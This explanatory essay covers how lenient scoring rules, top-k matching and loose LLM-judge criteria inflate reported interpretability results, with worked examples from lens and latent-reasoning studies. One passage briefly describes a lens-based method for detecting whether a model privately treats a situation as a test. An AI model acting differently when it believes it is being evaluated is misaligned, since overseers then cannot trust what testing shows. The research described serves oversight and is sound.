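# How lenient success criteria inflate reported interpretability

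## How an interpretability result becomes a percentage

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network in terms a person can follow. Engineers choose how a network learns, but nobody writes the calculation it ends up performing, and the finished network consists of millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. Much of the current interest in interpretability comes from AI safety. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the gap between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it may widen as models grow.

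Researchers usually summarize how well an interpretability method works with a single figure, the headline rate, such as 54% of cases explained or an average score of 0.7. They get this figure by applying a scoring rule, the full procedure that turns the method's output into a pass, a fail or a number. A scoring rule is lenient if false or empty explanations often pass, and the headline rate can then be well above the share of explanations that are true.

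### The parts of a network and the methods that describe them

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers. The lists then go through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result to them. A token's numbers at a given layer are its activations there. A neuron is a single unit of the calculation that outputs one number.

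Some neurons roughly stand for one concept, but many are strongly active for several concepts that people would consider unrelated. Much of the field has therefore moved on to studying features. A feature is usually a direction in the activations, meaning a weighted mix of many neurons, that researchers propose as the network's version of one concept. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activity should predict that the concept is present, and that changing the feature should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. Many scoring rules check only whether the activity predicts the concept.

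Researchers make a different claim with each family of methods. A neuron explanation is a short text, such as "words about weather", that they claim describes which inputs make a neuron active. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an extra network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary, and researchers claim that each entry is a concept the model works with. A lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words, which should show what the model is disposed to say. The Jacobian lens from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, finds for each word in the vocabulary the internal pattern that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and the connections between them, and researchers claim that it produces a particular behaviour, such as working out who received the gift in a sentence about giving.

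### From a sample of items to a score

Take an invented but ordinary case: a paper reports that its method correctly explained 54% of the features in an SAE.

Researchers have to choose which features to test and which text to test them on. Rarely active features are awkward to test and easy to leave out, and the remaining features may be the simpler ones in the dictionary. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) required ten activating examples for every feature, which reduced the number of features they could score on one model by 51%. The choice of text matters too, because human raters often see only the inputs that activate a neuron most, so they never see a case where the explanation fits but the neuron is inactive.

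The method then returns a word, a ranked list, a sentence, or a diagram of components. Longer or vaguer outputs pass more easily. Ten candidate words are more likely to include the target than one, and a description like "text about human activity" fits almost any passage.

A judge, either a person or a language model, now decides whether the output matches. The score depends heavily on what the judge counts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a toy example in which a neuron is active for pets and the test set holds six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the score is the share of neuron-activating pictures that the explanation fits, "pet" gets 100%, but so does "animal", which wrongly predicts activity for half the set. If the score is instead the share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron, "animal" drops to 50%, but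 "dog" gets 100% although it misses the cat. "Pet" alone gets 100% if the measure counts both kinds of error, for example by dividing the number of pictures that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron by the number that do either. "Dog" then scores 67% and "animal" 50%.

Scores on a sliding scale need a pass mark, and a pass mark means little unless readers know what score guessing would get. One of the scores in van der Ben and colleagues' comparison is a correlation, where guessing gives 0. Another measures how well a judge sorts active from inactive passages, where guessing gives 0.5. A pass mark of 0.5 is therefore demanding for the correlation, but a judge flipping a coin would reach it about half the time on the sorting score.

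Researchers combine the individual results into a share or an average. If they try several layers or several wordings and count a feature as explained when any attempt passes, the rate rises even if the explanations are no better. A stable average can also hide unstable rankings of individual features. In van der Ben and colleagues' tests on one model, the average sorting score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text, but the ten best features from one random draw of examples overlapped with the ten best from another draw about as much as expected by chance.

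The last step is to compare the rate with a baseline. A rate of 54% looks respectable next to zero, but much less so if 45% of the explanations still pass after researchers shuffle them among the features. Shuffling is a null control, which applies the same scoring rule where the claim should be false. Networks with random weights can serve the same purpose, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes.

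### The false-pass rate

All these choices affect the share of false explanations that pass, which is the best definition of leniency. A criterion can look strict on paper and still pass most false explanations, and the way to find out is to test it on explanations known to be false.

Of the invented paper's 100 explanations, 20 are true. The rule passes 90% of the true ones and 45% of the false ones.

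| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True explanations | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| False explanations | 36 | 44 | 80 |
| All | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The headline rate is 54%, but only 18 of the 54 passing explanations are true, and this can happen without any cheating. Anyone who builds on an "explained" feature picked at random has a two-in-three chance of relying on a wrong explanation.

Undoing the distortion takes a line of algebra. The observed rate mixes two streams of passes:

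observed rate = true-pass rate × true share + false-pass rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

and with the numbers above, (54% − 45%) / (90% − 45%) = 9 / 45 = 20%.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it for screening tests in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to language models used as judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it in the form above,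 on the condition that the judge does better than guessing.

The formula also shows that a lenient rule tracks progress poorly. Under the invented rule, a method with no true explanations scores 45%, and a perfect one scores 90%. Doubling the share of true explanations from 20% to 40% raises the headline rate from 54% to 63%. If the share stays at 20% but the judge is loosened until 60% of false explanations pass, the rate rises to 66% without any improvement in the method.

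One reason not to correct every published rate is that the correction can magnify sampling error, because it divides by the difference between two pass rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as those rates approach each other. If they are equal, the formula divides by zero, and the headline rate carries no information about truth. In the invented case the gap is fairly large, at 45 points. Even so, with a hundred explanations and both pass rates known exactly, the corrected 20% has a standard error of about 11 points, which is too large to rule out zero at 95% confidence. Edwards and colleagues' 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 points, in part because the false alarm rate was estimated from one false positive among 32 uninfected people.

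The other reason is that somebody has to know which explanations are true. Lee and colleagues estimate a judge's error rates from a calibration set that humans have labelled, which works when humans can recognise a right answer. For a feature in the middle of a network, there may be no known right answer. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid this problem by using neurons in the final layer of image classifiers, where each neuron's function is known. But an error rate from the final layer may not hold twenty layers earlier, and Edwards and colleagues stress that the correction is valid only if the error rates carry over to the study being corrected. The false-pass rate also depends on which kinds of false explanation the method tends to produce. A rule that rejects "spreadsheet" for the pet neuron may well accept "animal", so testing the rule only on absurd explanations will make it look stricter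 than it is.

### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if it stays the same when the measurement is repeated, and valid if it measures what its users say it measures. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines language models as judges, takes this distinction from measurement theory. A score can easily be reliable without being valid, as when a rule passes everything and so returns 100% on every run.

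Van der Ben and colleagues tested only reliability, reasoning that an unstable score cannot be valid. They scored features repeatedly while varying the text, the random draw of examples, the language model that writes the explanations, or the wording. One of their scores has a language model predict a feature's activations from the explanation, then correlates the predictions with the actual activations. For that score, drawing new examples from the same text eliminated any agreement about which features were well explained. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when differences between features repeat perfectly, was about −0.02 on one model and −0.05 on the other. Rewording the explanations had little effect (0.86 and 0.93). This kind of noise inflates results when researchers select the ten best features and quote their scores, because some of the ten scored well by chance in that draw,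 although it does not by itself raise an average.

Whether a test is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives the example of a sentiment feature. Its activity may predict whether a text is positive, increasing it may make the model write more positively, or the model itself may use it to judge sentiment. A high prediction score is weak evidence for the third claim, so a paper that tests prediction and then draws conclusions about what the model "uses" has a validity problem, even if its scores are consistent.

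Rules can also be too strict. If a rule passes only 30% of true explanations and 1% of false ones, a method that is right four times out of five gets a headline rate of about 24%. Real structure can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Researchers often test a component by ablation, which means replacing its activations with zero or an average to see what changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that later parts of the network can partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. A rule that accepts a component only if removing it ruins the behaviour will therefore reject some components that normally produce that behaviour. Networks may also hold concepts for which people have no word, and a rule that requires a match with a dictionary term will count those as failures.

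### Leavitt and Morcos's diagnosis

Researchers criticized untested interpretability claims before language models were used as judges. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied on intuition and too seldom set up tests that its claims could fail, and that this had already misled researchers in two areas.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to the network's decision, such as a cat's ears. Leavitt and Morcos cited a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that many of these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses neither the network nor its training data. People find edges meaningful, so a picture of edges looks like a convincing explanation whatever the network is doing. Leavitt and Morcos also cited a study in which saliency maps did not help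 people predict how a network would answer questions about images.

The other area was single neurons. Researchers would find a neuron that was active mainly for one class of image, or for one sentiment, and treat it as a way to understand the whole network. Deleting such neurons gave mixed results. In image classifiers, highly selective neurons were no more important than hard-to-interpret ones when researchers deleted them one at a time, though deleting many at once suggested that selectivity helped slightly. In language models, deleting neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than deleting others, but removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" barely affected its network's ability to detect sentiment. Deletion shows only how a finished network performs without a part it was trained with, so Leavitt and Morcos separately tested penalising selectivity during training. The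 networks largely managed without it, and some performed better.

Their remedy starts with the wording of the claim. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of network function" is untestable because nobody can say what we would observe if it were false. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable, but finding some proves little without a count of how many would turn up by chance. A better claim is that deleting these neurons will lower accuracy. The strongest version in their paper predicts that deleting neurons selective for curves will hurt accuracy on round objects in proportion to the selectivity, and tests this against a rival prediction that directions spread over many neurons matter more. A headline rate with no null control is about as strong as the second claim, because it shows only that the researchers looked for explanations that pass and found some.

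Leavitt and Morcos also urged researchers to quantify their methods, and the field has largely done so. Its record on falsifiability is patchier. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, judge that mechanistic work now more often proposes weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses. They also find that intervening on a proposed feature often affects several behaviours at once, and can work on one input but fail on a similar one. In addition, they find that several features can seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

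## Counting a hit if any of the top k candidates matches

Researchers who use a lens often count a success if the expected word is among its top five or ten candidates. This is reasonable because an activation can hold several concepts at once, and the expected one may rank third. But accidental matches add up quickly across many ranks, layers and positions. LatentLens, a recent lens method, uses a top-5 rule. Methods that describe activations in full sentences have a similar problem when one sentence makes several claims.

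### How the logit lens makes its list

The simplest lens is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To pick the next token, the model rescales the last layer's activation, multiplies it number by number with each row, and adds up the products for each row. Each sum is the score, or logit, for that row's token, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

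The logit lens applies the same table to activations from earlier in the network. Suppose an activation is (2, 1), and the rows for "dog", "cat" and "car" are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, 1). The scores are 2, 1.5 and −1, so the lens returns "dog", "cat", "car", in that order.

The lens gives ten highest-scoring tokens for every activation, even one that holds nothing a word could express. It also assumes that a middle layer stores a concept along the same direction as the final layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that each layer may use whatever direction suits the next calculation, and only the last layers have to line up with the table. Where the assumption fails, the top ten may be mostly noise but can still contain the target.

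### The chance of an accidental hit

Say each candidate has a probability p of matching by accident, independently of the others. One candidate misses with probability 1 − p, and all k of them miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one accidental hit = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02, the formula gives:

| What may supply the hit | Candidates | Chance of an accidental hit |
|---|---|---|
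| Top 1 at one layer | 1 | 2% |
| Top 5 at one layer | 5 | 10% |
| Top 10 at one layer | 10 | 18% |
| Top 5 at any of nine layers | 45 | 60% |
| Top 5 at any of nine layers and ten positions | 450 | over 99% |

The rate of accidental hits depends on p, the chance that a single candidate matches by accident. Lenses favour common tokens and words related to the prompt, and on arithmetic problems their lists fill up with small numbers, all of which raises p. A judge who accepts related words raises it further. If a lens instead drew tokens evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000 and only one exact token counted, p would be 0.00002, and even 450 candidates would produce an accidental hit less than 1% of the time.

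Real candidates also depend on one another, which usually lowers the chance of a match. Each layer adds to the activation it receives, so neighbouring layers tend to produce similar lists. If all nine lists were identical, searching them all would leave the chance at 10%. If they behaved like three independent lists, it would be 26%. Near-synonyms within a list also lower the chance when related words count as matches. Dependence slightly raises the chance when only one exact token counts, because a list cannot contain that token twice. The chances for the five places then add up to 10%, instead of the 9.6% expected if the places were independent.

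Researchers therefore can't work out the false-pass rate from k alone and need a null control to measure it. They have good reason to search over layers, since a model may hold an intermediate result for only a few layers and nobody knows in advance which ones, but the null control has to search just as widely.

### Reasoning traces in hidden states

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, ran a search of this kind and reported enough detail to show how much each concession raises the success rate. They studied latent reasoning models, which feed their final-layer activation back in as the next input instead of writing out intermediate steps. These fed-back activations are called latent tokens. This method saves computation, but a person can no longer read the steps, which worries safety researchers who monitor written reasoning.

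Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested two designs, Coconut and CODI, each built on two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. All the models used six latent tokens. On two logic tasks, the models almost always gave the same answers without the latent tokens, so the search covered only school arithmetic problems. Each problem comes with a reference trace, a list of the steps that lead to the answer. A second dataset supplies other valid traces, for a median of five per problem.

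One of the problems concerns Carmen, who takes 10 minutes over a crossword and 5 over a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The reference trace is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. The search works backwards from the answer:

1. It checks that 70 is in the top ten at the position where the model answers.
2. It looks for 30 and 40 in the top ten of any earlier latent token.
3. For each of these it looks further back for the numbers that produce it: 10 and 3 for the 30, 5 and 8 for the 40.
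4. It counts the trace as found if every number turns up, with each operand before its result.

The search succeeds in Coconut on GPT-2 Small. The first latent token's list includes 3 and 10, the second's has 30 at the top, the fourth's includes 5 and 8, and the fifth's has 40 at the top.

Because latent tokens come from the final layer, the logit lens is more reliable here than in the middle of a network, and there are no layers to search. But the criterion for a match is lenient. It doesn't require plus and times signs to appear, because the models rarely show them. A number that takes several tokens counts as present if its first non-zero part appears, so "5" counts as 0.5. The most lenient rule allows numbers from the question to serve as operands even if no latent token shows them.

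Dilgren and Wiegreffe separate the effects of the concessions for the two GPT-2 models in the workshop version of their paper. The figures are shares of correctly answered problems.

| | One reference trace | One reference trace, question numbers allowed | Any accepted trace | Any accepted trace, question numbers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut on GPT-2 Small | 54% | 85% | 65% | 93% |
| CODI on GPT-2 Small | 5% | 61% | 8% | 71% |

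For Coconut, the rate climbs from 54% to 65% to 93% as the rule loosens, with no change in the model or the lens. For the other three models, allowing question numbers raises the rate for any accepted trace from 8–17% to 65–71%. The 65–93% range in the paper's abstract comes from the most lenient version of the rule.

Allowing question numbers is defensible because a model can look back at the question at any point. It doesn't need to copy the operands into its latent tokens, so a rule that requires copies will reject real reasoning. The 8–17% is probably too low for that reason. But with question numbers allowed, a two-step problem usually leaves only the intermediate result to find, which may be in any of about sixty places, and a one-step problem usually leaves nothing. Of the 400 problems that Coconut on GPT-2 Small answered correctly, 187 had two steps, and the search succeeded on 99%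 of those. On the thirteen five-step problems, it succeeded on 38%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the decline to the models' limited capacity for long traces, but a longer trace also gives the search more numbers to find, which makes the rule stricter.

The search also misses some valid traces. In one problem, Coconut appears to have merged two additions into one step, which none of the accepted traces contained. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude from such cases that their rates are a lower bound, but this is true only if accidental passes are rarer than misses.

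### Borrowed traces as a null control

To measure how often a search succeeds by chance, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched instead for five traces taken at random from other problems with the same number of steps. Even with question numbers allowed, they found at least one of the five in 2–8% of cases. Five is a fair number to compare because the median number of accepted traces was also five. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, they found a single borrowed trace 1% of the time and at least one of five 7% of the time. The formula gives about 5% for five tries at exactly 1% each, and 7% for five tries at 1.4%, which also rounds to 1%.

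The top-10 lists did not contain so many numbers that almost any trace could be found in them. If they had, the borrowed traces would have passed far more often.

The control is less informative about false traces that fit the problem. According to the published pseudocode, the search stops immediately if the trace's final answer is not among the top ten candidates at the answer position. A correct prediction always passes this check. A borrowed trace usually ends in a different number, so if the control used the same code, most borrowed traces would have failed before the search reached a latent token. Their operands also come from a different question. A harder control would keep the question and answer and change only the intermediate result, replacing it with one that can be computed from the question's numbers but isn't needed for the solution. In Carmen's problem, the list that includes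 5 and 8 also includes 80, which is 10 × 8 and is not used in the solution.

The same requirement affects the comparison between right and wrong predictions, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe treat as their main evidence. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, the search finds a correct trace in 93% of right predictions and 36% of wrong ones. But only 369 of the 793 wrong predictions had the correct answer in the top ten at the answer position, so the other 424 could not pass. If the 36% is a share of all wrong predictions, the search succeeded on about 77% of the 369, which is much closer to 93%. The model may have worked out both a right and a wrong solution in these cases, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe do find a wrong trace more strongly present. Or the rule may be easy to pass whenever the correct answer ranks near the top.

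Even when a trace is really present, the model may not use it to reach its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe call their evidence "correlational rather than causal". In a separate experiment, they replaced each latent token with its average over many problems, which removes whatever it held about the specific problem. Three of the models lost 25 to 32 points of accuracy. Coconut on Llama lost only 5.8 points, from 35.7%, so most of its correct answers apparently did not depend on the content of its latent tokens. The search still finds a trace in at least 65% of its correct answers. There is stronger evidence that CODI on Llama uses its traces, because Cywiński and colleagues, whom Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite, replaced activations directly and found that the model depends on its intermediate results.

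### Changing the numbers in the question

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method comes closer to a test that a reading could fail, and it doesn't require a known solution. They take the highest-ranked whole number at a latent token, assume it is the result of a step, and list the calculations that could have produced it. Then they change one number in the question, work out what each calculation would now give, and check whether the highest-ranked number has changed to the predicted value. They run three such checks on each step and count a trace as verified only if all its steps are verified.

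On 460 suitable problems, this method found and verified a trace for 93% of the correct answers given by Coconut on GPT-2 Small when only one of three checks had to succeed. The rate fell to 84% when two checks had to succeed and to 67% when all three did.

The loosest setting can accept a wrong calculation. In one question, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and a 10 appears later. One latent token has 17 at the top of its list of candidates. The correct calculation is 22 − 5, but 5 + 22 − 10 also gives 17. If the 22 is changed to 23, both calculations give 18, and the list shows 18. If the 5 is changed to 6, the wrong calculation gives 18, but the list shows 16, which matches the correct one. If the 10 is changed to 20, the wrong calculation gives 7, but the list still shows 17. The wrong calculation therefore passes one of the three checks, while the correct one passes all three.

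"At least one of three" is any-of-k matching again. If a false step passes a single check 20% of the time, and the checks are independent, it passes at least one of three 49% of the time, at least two 10%, and all three less than 1%. But requiring all three also rejects more true steps. A true step that passes each check 90% of the time passes all three only 73% of the time, and a trace of several such steps passes even less often. Models do fail checks on true steps, for example by miscalculating the altered problem. The 67% may therefore underestimate how often the traces are real, just as the 93% may overestimate it.

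Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim this method proves causal use either. It shows that a number in the list responds to the question as the proposed step predicts, but the later calculation might still not use that number. They also warn that both designs learned from written traces, so models that learn to reason in hidden states some other way may be much harder to interpret.

### The Jacobian lens

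Researchers have many more places to look in the middle layers of a large model. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced Anthropic's Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to read those layers better than the logit lens does. They nudge an activation slightly and measure how the final layer's activations change at the same position and every later one. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. Averaging it over positions and a thousand prompts gives one matrix, J, for each layer. The lens multiplies an activation by J and then applies the unembedding matrix. The resulting list of tokens shows what the activation would, on average, push the model to say now or later. If J leaves every activation unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

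The main claim is that the lens reveals concepts a model uses without saying them. For example, when Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens's lists for the middle layers include "spider", although the word is in neither the question nor the answer.

To compare lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that is absent from the input and different from the predicted output. They chose one position per prompt and counted the concept as recovered if the lens ranked it in the top k at any layer. They plotted the share of concepts recovered against k and measured the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two and a substantial lead on the other four.

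The paper reports results for 25 layers, so a top-10 search covers up to 250 places. Every lens gets the same number of places, which makes the ranking safer than any single score, but the extra places can raise some lenses' scores more than others'. For example, the tuned lens, which was included in the comparison, is trained to match the model's final output. It tends to repeat that output at layer after layer, so searching more layers adds few new guesses. The comparison also has no run with shuffled concepts, so it is unclear how high a score accidental matches would produce.

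Another experiment in the paper has a good control. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to think about something, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence. A trial counted as a success if the concept ranked first at any layer and any position, which is a very wide search. Without the instruction, the success rate was still about zero. A wide search can evidently be safe when only first place counts and the control searches just as widely. The paper also has evidence that does not depend on lists. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one intermediate concept for another inside the model, such as "ant" for "spider", the answer changed to match in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

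Every target in the lens comparison was a single-token word, which simplifies matching but leaves out concepts the lens handles badly. Barez and colleagues note that if the list contains only "photo", nobody can tell whether the concept is photoperiodism or something else that starts the same way.

### The outside review

Anthropic asked an outside interpretability researcher to review the paper publicly. The reviewer was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, mainly by the swaps and by an arithmetic example in which 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the order the calculation requires. With two junior colleagues, the reviewer reproduced several of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The reviewer considers the lens a noisy approximation that will miss some concepts and falsely detect others, recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming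 them, and asks for data on its false positives.

One of the reviewer's worries is that a top-k list can favour tokens whose scores vary more, even if they are no more relevant. Gurnee and colleagues found English words in the lists when Claude was working in Chinese, and took this as a sign that it partly thinks in English. But a token's score depends on the length of its row in the unembedding matrix as well as on the row's direction. Rows for English words may be slightly longer, perhaps because the words are common, and a longer row makes a token's scores vary more, both upwards and downwards. A top-k list shows only the highest scores. If two tokens' scores follow bell curves around zero and one curve is 20% wider, the token with the wider curve will score above three standard deviations of the narrower curve more than four times as often as the other token. The reviewer still thought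 the results pointed towards English, and did not think the paper's main claims depended on these results.

The review also points out that searching all layers hides a real difference between the two lenses. The Jacobian lens should help most in the earlier part of the middle layers, where the logit lens returns fragments. But intermediate concepts often persist into later layers, where the logit lens works well, so a rule that accepts a match at any layer gives the logit lens full credit even when it finds them only in those later layers.

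### The failed replication on GPT-2

In an independent replication on GPT-2, the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 did not help. The replicator concluded that it does not work on these models.

The target word in that test was the model's own top prediction for the next token. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at matching this prediction, and called this "a feature rather than a defect", so the GPT-2 result agrees with the original paper. A second test, on the words up to five places ahead, is closer to the claim because J averages over later positions, and the lens did worse there too. But the next few words of ordinary text are seldom the unspoken concepts that the lens is supposed to find. A fair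 test would measure how highly the lens ranks words like "spider" on questions that the model needs those concepts to answer, and GPT-2 may be too weak to answer many such questions.

A lens that ignores its input can still score well on next-token prediction by always guessing common tokens, because they are often correct. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Gurnee and colleagues, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from a learned constant that is the same for every prompt. The replicator ran into the same problem after deleting all but the largest 1% of the entries in J. The Jacobian lens began winning at 7 of 11 layers, but across 60 prompts its top-ranked token was always one of the same nine filler tokens, such as commas.

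*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measures next-token agreement and the detection of intermediate concepts separately on the open model Qwen3-8B. For next-token agreement, it counts how many consecutive layers, ending at the last, rank the true next token first. The original Jacobian lens averaged 0.94 layers. For intermediate concepts, it counts every combination of layer and position whose top ten contains any of the target tokens. The original lens averaged 18.7, and a version built only from the most influential fifth of position pairs averaged 22.1. This count is more informative than a single yes or no, because one lucky hit adds only one to the total. But the paper reports no count for wrong concepts, so part of the gain could come from tokens that the new version lists more often on every prompt.

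*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a stricter way to use the lens to detect whether a model privately treats a situation as a test. The researchers fixed the word lists and the layers in advance, choosing layers at 38–92% of the model's depth, the range that Gurnee and colleagues had found. In one version, they also subtracted the probability of a set of control words from that of the test-related words. The score measures how well the result separates the two kinds of behaviour, so a word that gets a high probability everywhere doesn't raise the score.

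## Loose definitions of a related concept

Accidental matches become more likely when the judge accepts related words, such as any word about buildings or cities for a picture of a tower. If each of five words fits by accident 10% of the time, at least one fits 41% of the time. LatentLens is a good case to study because it includes the judge's full instructions and reports how often patches pass when the model has learned very little.

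### How LatentLens reads an image

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connector converts each list into a format the language model accepts. The language model then processes these converted lists, called visual tokens, together with the tokens of the written question. Engineers can make this work by training only the connector, which is surprising because the language model learned only from text. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) investigated whether visual tokens resemble words inside the language model.

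Older lenses compare a visual token with a fixed table. The logit lens uses the unembedding matrix, and EmbeddingLens uses the table that turns words into numbers at the model's input. LatentLens compares it with words as the model represents them in the middle of a phrase:

1. Krojer and colleagues run about three million short image descriptions, such as "stone tower with gold clocks", through the language model. They store the activations at eight layers, with at most 20 contexts for each token in the vocabulary.
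2. They take the activation of one visual token and compute its cosine similarity with every stored activation. This measure is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. They return the five most similar stored words, each with the phrase it came from.

For a patch of a clock tower, one of the five words might be "clocks", from the phrase above. The judge receives only these five words because whole phrases distracted it and made its verdicts inconsistent.

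### What the judge accepts

The judge, GPT-5, gets the image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, a close-up of the box, and the five words. It decides whether each word belongs to one of three categories.

| Category | What the word describes | Share | Most frequent words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Something visible in the box | 65% | black, white, gray |
| Abstract | A broader idea connected with the box | 19% | foreground, background, backdrop |
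| Global | Something elsewhere in the image | 16% | google, arrows, helicopters |

A patch counts as interpretable if at least one of its five words fits any category. The categories are so wide that a word fails only if it has nothing to do with the picture. Abstract words include emotions, activities and, in the words of the prompt, "anything deemed semantically related to the region or the whole image context". A global word describes "something that exists elsewhere in the full image". For a patch of plain sky in a photo of a street with a bus, "blue" would pass as concrete, "peaceful" as abstract and "bus" as global, although only "blue" describes the patch.

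Under this rule, 68% of visual tokens counted as interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with the logit lens, averaged over 15 models and all the layers tested. Krojer and colleagues trained nine of the models by pairing three language models with three vision encoders. Among the other six, which were existing models, Molmo-7B-D averaged 86% with LatentLens, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B averaged only 33–35%. The abstract's claim that most visual tokens are interpretable "across all studied models and all layers" is therefore wrong for those two.

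The lay summary of *LatentLens* goes further, saying that the hypothesis "proved correct" and that most visual tokens resemble words inside the model. It doesn't mention the scoring rule, so readers are unlikely to realize that a patch can count as interpretable because of a helicopter in the opposite corner of the image.

### Words and patches

The 65% share of concrete matches appears to count words, not patches. The figure that gives this share also lists how often each word occurred, such as 201 times for "black", and one patch can supply up to five words in different categories. So multiplying 68% by 65%, which gives 44%, probably doesn't show how many patches would pass a concrete-only rule. The accompanying text also gives a different share for concrete words, 70–75%.

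The published shares are compatible with a concrete-only rate anywhere from about 18% to 68%. The rate would stay at 68% if every interpretable patch had at least one concrete word. It would fall to about 18% if some patches had five concrete words each and all the others had a single abstract or global one, because concrete words could then make up 65% of the total while appearing in only 27% of the interpretable patches. Neither extreme is likely. The judge already returns a separate list of concrete words for each patch, so Krojer and colleagues could get the real figure by counting the patches where that list isn't empty.

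Concrete matches can also be uninformative, because a box that covers nine patches often contains something black or white. But colour words make up only about 3–6% of all the words LatentLens returns, so they can't account for most of the passes. "Foreground" and "background" are a bigger concern in the abstract category, because nearly every part of a photo belongs to one or the other.

### Agreement with human annotators

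To check the judge, Krojer and colleagues themselves annotated 1,020 cases across the three lenses, with an average of 1.8 annotators per case. They saw the image, the box and the five words, and marked each word as concrete, abstract, global or unrelated. A case passed if most of its annotators marked at least one word as related.

The judge reached the same verdict as the humans in 84.4% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68. Researchers usually describe that as substantial agreement. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 51% of cases.

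This agreement is good evidence that GPT-5 applies the definition much as its authors do, but it isn't evidence that the definition is good, because both sides used the same three categories and the same any-of-five rule. If the human and the judge both accept "bus" for the patch of sky, they agree whether or not the visual token contains any information about a bus. Loosening the definition would not lower kappa if both sides applied the looser version in the same way.

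The agreement figures don't give a false-pass rate either. The judge and the humans disagreed in about 159 cases, but Krojer and colleagues do not report how many of these the judge passed and the humans failed. They also give one figure for all three lenses together. Some of the logit lens's output is code fragments and broken words, which are easy to reject, so agreement on LatentLens's more plausible words could be lower.

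A study could test the definition by showing annotators the five words alongside patches from several images and asking them to pick the patch the words came from. If "background", "white" and "standing" satisfy the definition but don't let annotators pick out the patch, the definition is too loose.

### How often barely trained models pass

The simplest null control would give the judge five words that LatentLens had returned for a different image. Krojer and colleagues do not report this control, but they retrained one of their models several times, changing one thing each time, and two of those versions can serve as rough substitutes. All the versions below combine the language model OLMo-7B with the vision encoder CLIP.

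| Training of the connector | Interpretable patches |
|---|---|
| Detailed captions (baseline) | 72.3% |
| Same, with a different random seed | 72.7% |
| One-sentence captions | 69.8% |
| Detailed captions, first 100 of 12,000 steps | 11.7% |
| Location task | 38.1% |

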